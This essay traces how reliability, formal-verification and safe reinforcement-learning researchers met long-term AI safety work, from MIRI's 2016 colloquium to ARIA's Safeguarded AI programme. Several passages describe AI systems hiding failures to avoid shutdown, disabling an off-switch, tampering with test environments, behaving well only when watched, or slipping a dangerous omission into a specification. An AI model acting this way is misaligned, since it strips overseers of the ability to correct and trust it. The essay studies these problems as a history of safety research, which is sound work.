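Tom Dietterich took part in three meetings in a little over a month in 2016. He spoke at the Berkeley office of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He also helped to organise a workshop at a machine-learning conference in New York and gave a talk at a White House event in Pittsburgh. At all three, reliability researchers met people who worried about superintelligence. Dietterich spoke to many other audiences that year. Kumar's list of his talks includes one at a New York University conference in January, where he also joined a side meeting with Henry Kissinger and Max Tegmark of FLI. In May he spoke at a workshop in Shenzhen held by the telecoms company Huawei, using the same title as his presidential address to AAAI. His visit to MIRI, like his talk for Huawei,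 does not by itself show that he shared his host's aims.

### Three weeks at MIRI

MIRI held its colloquium with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford, from 27 May to 17 June. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, admission and meals were free and some visitors could claim their travel costs. The programme covered, in turn, transparency, robustness, the specification of human preferences, and agents that affect one another. MIRI listed relevant research projects under these themes, including the FLI-funded projects of Dietterich, Stefano Ermon, Brian Ziebart and Daniel Weld. Ziebart and Weld are not among the speakers, so a name on the programme doesn't establish that the person attended.

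MIRI introduced the robustness week with problems from both traditions. It noted that the usual statistical guarantees fail when the test data differ from the training data, which was the problem that concerned Dietterich. It added that systems capable of planning "may have incentives to conceal failures" if people would shut them down for failing.

Seventeen people gave talks. Alan Fern, Dietterich's colleague at Oregon State, spoke about recognising and explaining uncertainty, part of their FLI project. Ermon described ways to calculate probabilities with proven accuracy, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan discussed trading algorithms in financial markets. Stuart Russell opened the series by calling for AI to be reoriented towards "provably beneficial systems". Other speakers from the long-term side included Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Stuart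 Armstrong and Jan Leike of FHI.

MIRI published abstracts for 14 of the 17 talks, and only four mention AI with general or unlimited intelligence. The other ten include abstracts by Russell, Critch and Armstrong, whose long-term concerns are well documented, so a technical abstract that leaves out superintelligence is weak evidence of what its author believes. FLI's grant summaries are better evidence because applicants had to give their reasons in them.

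MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that the weekend on preferences attracted the most excitement, and that a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley inspired much discussion. Hadfield-Menell asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without waiting, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person stops only the bad plan, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it leaves the switch alone. Even if the person decides wrongly one time in ten, the robot expects 5 from waiting, so it still waits.

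If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth +10, waiting for the same fallible person is worth only 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell showed that, in general, a robot that is certain about what people want will either resist correction or be useless, even if the person makes only slight mistakes. Dietterich also wanted machines to ask for help when they needed it, but he studied uncertainty about the world, not about what people want.

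More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, but on average 15 were present on any day. The average participant therefore came for less than a third of the programme, and someone who heard Fern in the first week could easily have missed Hadfield-Menell in the third. MIRI says that the event started some new collaborations. Of the projects it describes, the one with the most named contributors is a set of test environments for problems such as safe interruption. Ten people contributed ideas or helped to build them, including Christiano, Armstrong, Dario Amodei and David Krueger, but not Dietterich, Fern or Ermon.

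### Two talks about misleading tests

Dietterich's talk on transparency and Jim Babcock's talk the following week both dealt with the danger that a system passes a test it should have failed. In *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, Dietterich (2016) wanted people to understand AI systems so that they could trust, work with and repair them. His examples included self-driving cars, surgical robots and weapons. He noted that engineers need to generate complex test scenarios, for instance by adding simulated weapons to carry-on bags, and warned that the scenarios must contain no "tells" the AI system could exploit. He cited the "tank in the trees" problem, named after an old and possibly invented story about a program that seemed to spot tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

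Babcock discussed how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, while researchers test it. He warned that a misbehaving AGI might tamper with the test environment to reach the internet or change the results.

Both would distrust a good score, and a more realistic test would help with both problems. But a baggage scanner that relies on a tell gains nothing by passing, so engineers can fix that fault by finding the tell and removing it. Babcock's AGI might look for another way around after every repair, so engineers would have to secure the test against the AGI as well as improve the test data. Dietterich did propose that engineers define bad outcomes and use AI search methods to look for likely paths to them. Such a search could cover tampering if someone listed it as a bad outcome, but his slides don't mention a machine that deliberately misleads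 its testers.

The two groups came closer on how to explain reasoning too long for a person to follow. Dietterich warned that some of what an AI system knows may have no short description, just as some theorems may have no short proof. Participants at the colloquium discussed a possible remedy from complexity theory called an interactive proof, in which a checker with little computing power puts a series of partly random questions to a much more powerful prover. The checker will almost certainly detect a false claim, even though it never works through the whole argument. MIRI's recap describes this as a way for powerful AI systems to convey complicated reasons to people, and does not mention whether Dietterich's slides prompted the idea. A practical version would have served both traditions, because a method that exposes a dishonest prover also works with an honest one.

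### Reliable machine learning in New York

On 23 June the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a one-day workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) names six organisers: Dietterich; Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford; Adrian Weller of Cambridge; and Critch and Taylor of MIRI. They wanted methods with provable guarantees that would keep AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", a phrase close to the wording of FLI's 2015 letter.

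In the workshop's call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how a system could identify bad inputs and act conservatively, how it could adapt when new data have nothing in common with its training data, and how people could monitor a large system and intervene. He also asked what an autonomous agent should do in a radically new situation when it is uncertain about its "loss function", the measure of how bad each outcome is. This last question is close to Hadfield-Menell's. Steinhardt did not ask whether a system might resist intervention or when machines might surpass people.

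Kumar gives an account of the discussion, in which four questions stand out:

- How can researchers estimate causes and effects, for example from medical records that nobody collected as part of an experiment?
- How can a classifier withstand an attacker who tampers with its training or test data?
- How can a system that learns by trial and error take account of risk, instead of aiming only for a good average, when its model may be wrong and its observations incomplete?
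- How can engineers guarantee that a learned policy meets a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the robot always returns to its charger before the battery runs out"?

Participants also recommended using a "red team" to corrupt the data deliberately, and checking that they were measuring the right thing. Dietterich thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions" and that the work was excellent.

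He was describing a community that shared technical questions. All four would matter even to someone who never expected AI to become more capable than people. They also matter for advanced AI, but they leave much of the problem of goals unaddressed.

Two of the organisers, Taylor and Dietterich, had different expectations of AI. In August, Taylor presented a MIRI research agenda with three colleagues. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) is about how to train "smarter-than-human AI systems" to do large, useful tasks, on the assumption that AGI "might be developed soon". Dietterich had told GiveWell two years earlier that he saw little incentive to build general-purpose AI. He and Taylor could still run a workshop together because none of the questions in the call for papers depended on which of them was right.

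### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh workshop took place the following week. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) describes it as the third of four public meetings on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was hosting with partners that year. William Scherlis, who directed Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Software Research, organised the workshop. He thought engineers had "a window of opportunity" to build safety into AI while their working practices were still forming.

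Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was meant to bring together different groups from those at MIRI. Its organisers asked how AI researchers, the people who apply AI, and the assurance community, whose job is to establish that systems are safe, could collaborate productively. The published questions concerned systems that change as they learn, systems that interact with other learning systems, and a car that has to get its driver's attention and hand over control on a rainy night in a construction zone. "Control" here included the driver's control of the car, but the announcements did not raise the possibility that a machine might try to keep control.

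Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 17 speakers besides the hosts at the public workshop in Pittsburgh on 28 June. They came from universities, companies and government agencies, and none is listed under an organisation concerned with existential risk. Dietterich shared a session with Michael Littman, who had dismissed AI doomsday as science fiction the year before. The long-term side was represented on the preparatory day, 27 June, when Richard Mallah of FLI spoke at an exploratory technical workshop co-sponsored by the university's computer-security research centre. Amodei, then at Google Brain, and Eric Horvitz also spoke that day.

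The White House had also asked the public for written comments, and MIRI published excerpts from them. In a submission under Stephen Smith's name, AAAI called for government funding and a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that losing control of an AI system was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". AAAI was worried about speed and scale, since automated traders, for example, already made decisions faster than people could monitor them. It suggested that government consider limiting both in some settings to preserve human oversight.

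AAAI's comparison to a runaway train fits a trading program that runs too fast for its supervisors. It doesn't fit the kind of system MIRI described in its robustness week, which could hide its faults from the engineers who might stop it. AAAI and MIRI both used the language of control and wanted safety research, but they disagreed about whether advanced AI posed a new kind of problem.

Other respondents shared even more of their vocabulary but gave different reasons for the research. Bostrom's institute recommended work on scalable oversight and reward hacking to address "long term concerns". X, the research company formerly called Google X, named the same two problems among the right challenges for making "better and safer real-world products".

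In its report that October, the White House concluded that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. MIRI called the result "very promising", chiefly because the report acknowledged the debate and recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Both sides could welcome more safety research, but the White House's argument works only while the same policies suit both cases. If the fears were justified, it might eventually make sense to delay a profitable system that had passed every ordinary reliability test.

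### One workshop under two names

A follow-up to the New York workshop was held that December at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller stayed on as organisers, and Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined them. CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, co-sponsored the workshop. The invited talks included *Learning Reliable Objectives* (Dragan, 2016), on the goals of learning systems, and *Building and Validating the AI behind the Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, 2016), on software that keeps aircraft apart.

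The organisers of the NIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* described their aim as strengthening "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems". CSER counted the workshop's 29 papers as work "in AI safety" and valued such meetings because they "embed safety in the wider field". Both descriptions may be fair, but CSER's doesn't show how many of the contributors had existential risk in mind. The organisers asked how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale at which human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible". That question matters greatly for advanced AI, though their examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.

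The 2017 edition of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* returned to ICML with the same two examples. The organisers invited researchers from game theory and cognitive science as well as security and reinforcement learning. They listed robustness, awareness of change and adaptation as their main concerns, and dropped human monitoring from the list. This suggests that the series had not moved towards advanced AI after its first year, even though an existential-risk centre was among its sponsors.

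Two more workshop series began in 2019, SafeAI at AAAI's annual conference and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Their names alone are poor evidence of a new subject, since CSER had already applied the word "safety" to 29 papers from a workshop on reliability engineering.

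## Formal verification researchers

André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon had also analysed the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Mykel Kochenderfer discussed at the NIPS workshop in 2016. The group used a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step.

People who worry about losing control of AI have a particular reason to want proofs as well as tests, because a capable system might behave well only when it knows someone is testing it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the paper behind FLI's 2015 letter, recommended verification for safety-critical machines such as self-driving cars, and argued that engineers should be able to verify the designs of AI systems as well as the software underneath. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), FLI's Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro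 made the much stronger claim that building machines that provably meet human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". The academics who develop verification methods have mostly promised less.

### How a proof of safety works

A proof of safety needs a model of the machine and its surroundings, a specification of what must never happen, and an argument that nothing the model allows can violate the specification. A car approaching a stopped lorry is a simple version of the problems Platzer works on. The specification is that the car never reaches the lorry. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at *b* needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking at 6 m/s², it needs 900/12, or 75 m.

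But a computer drives the car and checks the distance only every half-second. If it has just decided to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car travels 15.25 m before the next check. By then it is doing 31 m/s and needs another 80 m to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the lorry is more than about 95 m away. For any acceleration *A* and checking interval *ε*, the gap it needs is

*v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1) × (½*Aε*² + *vε*).

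The drive may last for any number of half-seconds, so the proof cannot check them one at a time. It relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. Here the invariant is that the gap exceeds the car's current stopping distance. Braking preserves it because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. Accelerating also preserves it, because the controller speeds up only when the gap is large enough for another half-second of acceleration. The gap therefore never reaches zero.

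Platzer told MIRI that he saw the practical need for his methods when someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System. The point where a train starts to brake had been chosen from a few simulations, and the trains in the model collided when their speed rose only a little. A braking point chosen this way is fragile because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 10 per cent faster needs 21 per cent more room to brake.

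Now suppose ice halves the braking to 3 m/s². The safe gap grows from about 95 m to about 175 m. A controller that still uses the old model will accelerate with the lorry 96 m away, brake half a second later, and hit it at nearly 80 km/h. The proof contains no error. Platzer described this kind of result as a "true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality".

An engineer who expects ice can write a more cautious model, in which the car's deceleration under braking may take any value from 3 to 6 m/s². The proof then covers both icy and dry roads, but on a dry road the car starts braking 80 m earlier than it needs to. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't. If the engineer adds enough possibilities, the proof will work only for a car that stays parked.

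A failed proof can also expose an unnoticed assumption. Platzer's group proved a robot controller safe among moving obstacles, and his postdocs complained that it avoided narrow doorways. Its caution was justified, because something could rush out from behind the door frame before the robot could see it. An unverified controller built by others had collided with obstacles in such partly hidden places. Its designers had assumed that walls stay still but overlooked that something could come around a corner.

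### What verification researchers told MIRI

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed several people in the field in 2013 and 2014. In January 2014 Jacob Steinhardt, who later helped run the Reliable Machine Learning workshops, advised him on how to reach other researchers. According to notes published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt said he would have talked about poorly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had already drafted such a piece, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited by the approach.

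Muehlhauser asked both Platzer and Gerwin Klein what they thought of Levitt's 1999 argument that robots in the open world would meet events nobody had modelled, and would therefore have to weigh probabilities and values for themselves instead of relying on conventional control theory. He also asked which methods would best assure the safety of "the highly autonomous systems of the future".

Platzer answered that decision theory requires more models, not fewer. A robot that weighs its options needs a model of its own beliefs, of how perception should change them, and of the cost of each action. He added that even simple planning problems can be NP-hard, and that a correct decision is useless if it arrives half an hour late. He therefore wanted engineers to prove responses safe before the robot sets off. A year later, Dietterich used the same fact about NP-hardness to question the idea of an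 intelligence explosion.

Klein had led the team that proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million in Linux. He told MIRI that autonomous vehicles could have two controllers, a clever one for normal driving and a simple, well-verified one that monitors for danger and takes over if necessary. A drone's simple controller might fly it home. This works as long as the simple controller can detect danger and the clever one cannot disable it. Both conditions would be in doubt if the system were more capable than its designers.

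Klein thought that programs which do their own reasoning were "still closer to science fiction than reality". He said they could still be made safe if their reasoning was sound and engineers could explore its consequences in the expected situations. But he said nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, "because you just don't know what it will do", and people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people. This is close to MIRI's own worry, though Klein treated it as a limit on what engineers should build and doubted that regulators would allow such a system.

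Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool gave the most optimistic answer about advanced AI. He designs systems in which a small set of logical rules makes the important decisions and more complicated parts handle the rest. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), Muehlhauser asked whether such a decision-maker could stay in charge of machines that, several decades later, approached fully general human-like reasoning. Fisher thought it could, but he would keep it as small as possible because proofs become very hard to carry out as the number of rules grows.

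In Fisher's design, the lower parts make plans and the decision-maker chooses among them. If the planners became much more capable than the decision-maker, it might approve a plan whose consequences it couldn't foresee, and a proof about its rules would not help. Fisher did want to verify beliefs and intentions as well as outward behaviour. One of his examples was a proof that when a robot is asked something, there is at least an 80 per cent probability that it will believe someone has made the request and intend to reply within 30 seconds. Proofs about intentions would be useful to anyone worried about deceptive machines, but they require a machine that represents its intentions explicitly, as Fisher's do. Neural networks generally don't.

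MIRI itself was more pessimistic. Its *Groundwork AI Safety Engineering* (2014) described existing AI software as hard to verify, and argued that machines with general intelligence would also violate many human intuitions about how intelligent agents behave.

Platzer, Klein and Fisher did not mention human extinction in these interviews, and Muehlhauser did not ask them about it. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what they thought people could prove, but not of what they feared. Platzer explained why he does the work by quoting Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist later at Columbia, who had asked how to give people computer-controlled physical systems "they can bet their lives on". *Research Interests of André Platzer*, on his website, still gives almost the same goal.

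### Verified artificial intelligence

All three had placed the verified part of a system outside any large neural network. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry asked what it would take to include learned components in the proof as well, and named five challenges.

- **The environment.** A self-driving car shares the road with people whose behaviour is hard to model, and its designers may not even know which kinds of object it will meet.
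- **The specification.** Nobody can write a formula that says exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.
- **The learning system.** A neural network may have millions of parameters, and further training can change what it does.
- **The computation.** Methods for generating test data and searching for proofs must cope with systems of that size.
- **The design.** Engineers should build systems to be correct from the start, because proving it afterwards may be impossible.

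Klein had made the last point about ordinary software, and disliked what someone had called "post-mortem verification". The reasons Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry gave for the work were also practical: learning systems were entering cars and other machines whose failures can kill.

Seshia gets around the second challenge by specifying the behaviour of the whole car. "Never hit the lorry" is easy to state, unlike "classify every image correctly". In the braking example, the proof requires the camera to report the lorry while it is still more than 95 m away, but not to tell a distant crow from a pigeon. Seshia and his colleagues proposed software that works out such requirements for each component automatically. By 2022 they had expanded the programme to 15 principles, which also cover simplified models of neural networks and checks that continue while the system runs.

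### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) brought together researchers from the verification and long-term traditions and gave a common name to several existing research programmes. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro from the long-term side. They also include Seshia and Wing, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, Clark Barrett of Stanford, and Joseph Halpern of Cornell, a logician known for his work on causation.

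Their design has the same parts as the braking proof. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the effects predicted by the model meet the specification. The guarantee may be a full proof or only an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect. A chatbot's advice or a robot's plan would have to pass this check, just as a driver's request to accelerate has to pass the 95-metre rule.

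The proposed uses differ greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program into another language and proving that both versions do the same thing. Another is an AI system whose plans for altering the climate "verifiably stabilise" it without harming ecosystems.

To explain their motives, Dalrymple and colleagues report that "a number of prominent AI experts" believe advanced AI may threaten human survival, because goals are hard to specify, greater intelligence is an advantage in a conflict, and a system may fail to adopt even a well-specified goal. They add that other experts emphasise disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and conclude that the two views are compatible and lead to similar technical problems. An author could sign this account without believing that extinction is likely. But they define the safety problem to include systems more intelligent than people, and call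 this problem "fundamentally hard", so the signatories accepted superhuman AI as a legitimate subject for engineering.

### Can anyone model the world, or harm?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson raised the objection to the plan that the ice example suggests. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. On this view, a proof that an AI system will do no harm in the world would require a model that nobody can build.

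Dalrymple and colleagues had given three replies to the general form of this objection. They pointed out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a plan with a proof covering *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. Suppose the braking controller's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each half-second check. After 1,000 checks, just over eight minutes, the guaranteed probability of safety is still 99.9 per cent. If the chance is one in a thousand, it falls to 37 per cent. The bound is useful only if someone can justify *ε*, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations that matter most.

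They also argued that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so an accurate picture must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while a safety model has to cover every route. The attacker's knowledge may also take a form that no person can read or check. Their strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and building a formal model at least requires writing them down where others can challenge them.

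Nora Ammann, another of the 17, defended the plan further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wrote that the model must be accurate but need not be exact, so it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. This is the over-approximation that covers both dry roads and ice. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on the software-testing library Hypothesis and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied that it was "risible" to claim such models could be both sound and "non-vacuous", meaning precise enough to permit anything useful. Another commenter asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology to prove that an AI system would not manipulate people. The braking model works because a car's possible movements over half a second fall within narrow limits, whereas the effects of a conversation can vary widely.

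The specification is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the person who takes it. Engineers could specify something measurable instead, but a capable system that optimises for this substitute may satisfy it while causing the harm it was meant to exclude. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help to write and criticise specifications. They also recommend starting with tasks where the specification is simple, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

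Omohundro's defence of the plan, in a comment on Ammann's post, shows how much easier those tasks are. A critic had raised the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. Omohundro replied that a biosafety board, not software, would decide which sequences are safe for humans, and that the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing outside the board's approved list. Engineers can plausibly prove that. But the 2024 paper, which he also signed, includes a more ambitious example in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit. That would require a model of how molecules cause disease, and Dickson's objection applies fully to it.

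### What the co-authors signed

The plan for the paper came from researchers focused on long-term AI safety. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple, one of its two lead authors, credit the plan largely to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government's first AI safety summit, where they discovered how similar their research programmes were. Seshia was one of six core authors, and Abate, Barrett, Halpern and Wing were among nine contributing authors.

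All five co-authored the 2024 paper, which claims that critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees and that testing alone cannot supply them. They did not sign Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier claim that proof is the only path to safety. The 2024 paper's abstract argues for "the necessity of this approach", but its discussion section accepts that interpreting a neural network and proving things about it directly might also work, and recommends a portfolio of methods. The paper does not reveal how likely any of the five thinks human extinction is, or whether they would prioritize it over nearer harms.

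Their separate work shows that some of them reached verification by another route. Wing had argued for it in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), which starts from the complaint that AI systems already in streets and homes can be brittle and unfair. Seshia's programme began with the five challenges of 2016. Dalrymple and colleagues list both as central examples of guaranteed safe AI, next to Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. This is a reasonable way to classify methods, but a reader could mistake it for evidence of a shared history or shared fears.

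Being named in a paper does not necessarily mean agreeing with it. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, but declined an offer to become a co-author because he did not believe its core claims. His name still appears in the acknowledgements, among people thanked for "valuable contributions".

### Joseph Sifakis

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for helping to found model checking, in which a program automatically examines every state a system can reach. He has signed a public statement on AI risk, but his own writing describes the danger differently from Tegmark. In *AI* (2023), his slides for a Vienna conference, Sifakis called artificial general intelligence "an ill-defined term" and criticised the idea that machine learning would eventually reach it. In *How humans can control risks arising from AI* (2025), he called the concept vague because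 nobody can list all the mental tasks people can do.

His article describes three kinds of risk. Technological risks come from systems whose workings nobody can explain. Human risks come from misuse, overconfidence and companies that put sales before safety. His example is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which needs constant supervision despite its name. Systemic risks include monopolies, lost jobs and what he calls cognitive outsourcing, in which people let machines think for them and lose the ability to do it themselves. He does not mention extinction or a machine that resists control, although the article is a general survey of AI risk and could have covered both.

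Sifakis is also more doubtful than the guaranteed-safe group about what anyone can prove. He thinks engineers cannot certify current AI by reasoning about its design, as they can with a lift or an aircraft, and that the reliability critical uses demand is at present a "pipe dream". Strictly applying existing safety principles, he writes, would "rightly exclude" today's AI from such uses. He also dismisses most research on "aligned" and "ethical" AI as superficial, because it depends on mental processes that scientists poorly understand even in humans. His conclusions are as restrictive as those of many people who fear extinction, but he bases them on AI's failure to meet the ordinary standards of safety engineering rather than on a prediction about superintelligence.

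### Proofs written by machines

The British government has paid for the largest attempt to put the guaranteed-safe plan into practice, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme at its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the programme at first. Ammann writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original aim was to show that powerful AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that companies should release it only behind a verified gatekeeper.

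Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned to pay a team to train AI systems for the gatekeeper, but he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills. The agency therefore cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to software tools for building models and proofs. Ammann, who has since become director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on helping society withstand advanced AI, beginning with cybersecurity.

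One of Dalrymple's first targets was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This brought the programme close to work that Klein and Platzer had described to MIRI in 2014. Both had taken part in HACMS, a DARPA project to build vehicles with verified software. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS and whom MIRI also interviewed, is now ARIA's chief executive. She and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discuss the same methods as a defence against cyberattacks that use AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

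Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, and AI may change that. Ammann cites a test published in April 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific program without help, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People cannot review code as fast as AI now writes it. But AI can also write formal proofs, and by November 2025 it had reached the level of international mathematics olympiads. ARIA wants large groups of AI agents to produce software together with the proof that it works.

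Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote such a proof, because a small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Platzer's group had strong reasons to keep the kernel small even before AI wrote many proofs. Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) explains that the soundness of the group's earlier prover depended on 66,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a mistake. The soundness of the rebuilt version depends on about 2,000. Dalrymple adds that a kernel is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because a program can pass a test by handling only the cases in it, while a proof has to cover every possible case.

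This partly answers Sifakis. Even if an AI system is impossible to certify, people can certify what it produces if they can specify how the product should behave, as they can for a firewall. This approach helps much less with a system that acts continuously in the world or talks to people, because certification would then require a model of the system's surroundings and a definition of harm.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and check. She wants AI to help write those too, but acknowledges that its usefulness still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it is. An AI system trying to get a dangerous program approved would gain nothing by submitting a false proof, since the kernel would reject it, but it could propose a specification that leaves out the danger. An honest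 system could make the same omission by mistake, for example by proving in seconds that the braking controller meets a specification that doesn't cover ice.

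## Safe reinforcement learning researchers

André Platzer's braking proof starts from a model of how the car moves. In reinforcement learning, a program usually starts without such a model and learns what its actions do by trying them. It receives numerical rewards and gradually develops a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns more reward. The program has to make some mistakes to learn this way, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to limit the damage.

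Academics had studied safe reinforcement learning for decades before people worried about superintelligence took up their methods. Reinforcement learning specialists have since taken very different public positions on the danger of superintelligence. Michael Littman dismissed it as science fiction in 2015, while Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

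### A limit on expected cost

The usual way to state the problem keeps reward and harm separate. The program collects a reward *R* and runs up a cost *C*, and the designer wants the policy that solves

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*.

E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and *d* is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

Suppose a delivery robot can follow either of two policies. The fast one makes 12 deliveries a day and causes 0.3 collisions on average, while the slow one makes 8 deliveries and causes 0.05. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions a day, the robot does best by choosing the fast policy with probability 0.2 each day and the slow one otherwise. It then averages 0.1 collisions and 8.8 deliveries a day.

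The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would have to guess how large to make it. The robot always drives fast if the penalty equals the reward for 15 deliveries, and always drives slowly if it equals the reward for 17. Many methods for the constrained problem set the penalty automatically, raising it while the average number of collisions is above the limit and lowering it when the average falls below.

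The robot in this example stays within its limit but still drives dangerously about every fifth day, because the limit applies only to the average.

### Helicopters, robots and bankruptcies

García and Fernández (2015) made much the same complaint in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that constrained methods do not prevent "fatal consequences in the short term", and that a badly chosen limit makes a system too permissive or too restrictive.

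Their survey is a good record of what researchers in the field worried about before long-term safety researchers arrived. The journal received it in December 2013, before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and more than a year before FLI's meeting in Puerto Rico. The harms it describes include crashed helicopters, damaged robots, injuries and bankrupt companies. Its examples of constrained systems in real use include one that helped New York State collect taxes within legal and staffing limits.

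García and Fernández divide the methods into those that change what the program maximises and those that change how it explores. They illustrate the first kind with an example from a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger. Apart from a small later reward that is the same for both, one policy earns 311 points on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. A program that maximises its average chooses the first policy. One that maximises its worst result chooses the second, giving up one point on average to avoid the risk of earning only 44. But planning for the worst case can lead to a policy so pessimistic that the program achieves very little.

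Exploration is harder to make safe. A program that knows nothing about flying has to crash a helicopter to learn that crashing is bad, and it can't learn anything more with a wrecked helicopter. García and Fernández concluded that in dangerous settings the program needs some outside knowledge, such as demonstrations by a skilled pilot or advice from a teacher it can ask for help. They also described work by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, who restricted a program to policies that would, with a chosen probability, let it return to where it started. Irreversible damage is also central to the idea of an existential catastrophe, though on a far larger scale than the loss of one helicopter.

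### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas wanted people who are not experts in machine learning to be able to set the limits. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that the user describe an undesirable behaviour as a measurable quantity *g*, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of failure. The designer must then supply an algorithm *a* that, given data *D*, satisfies

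Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

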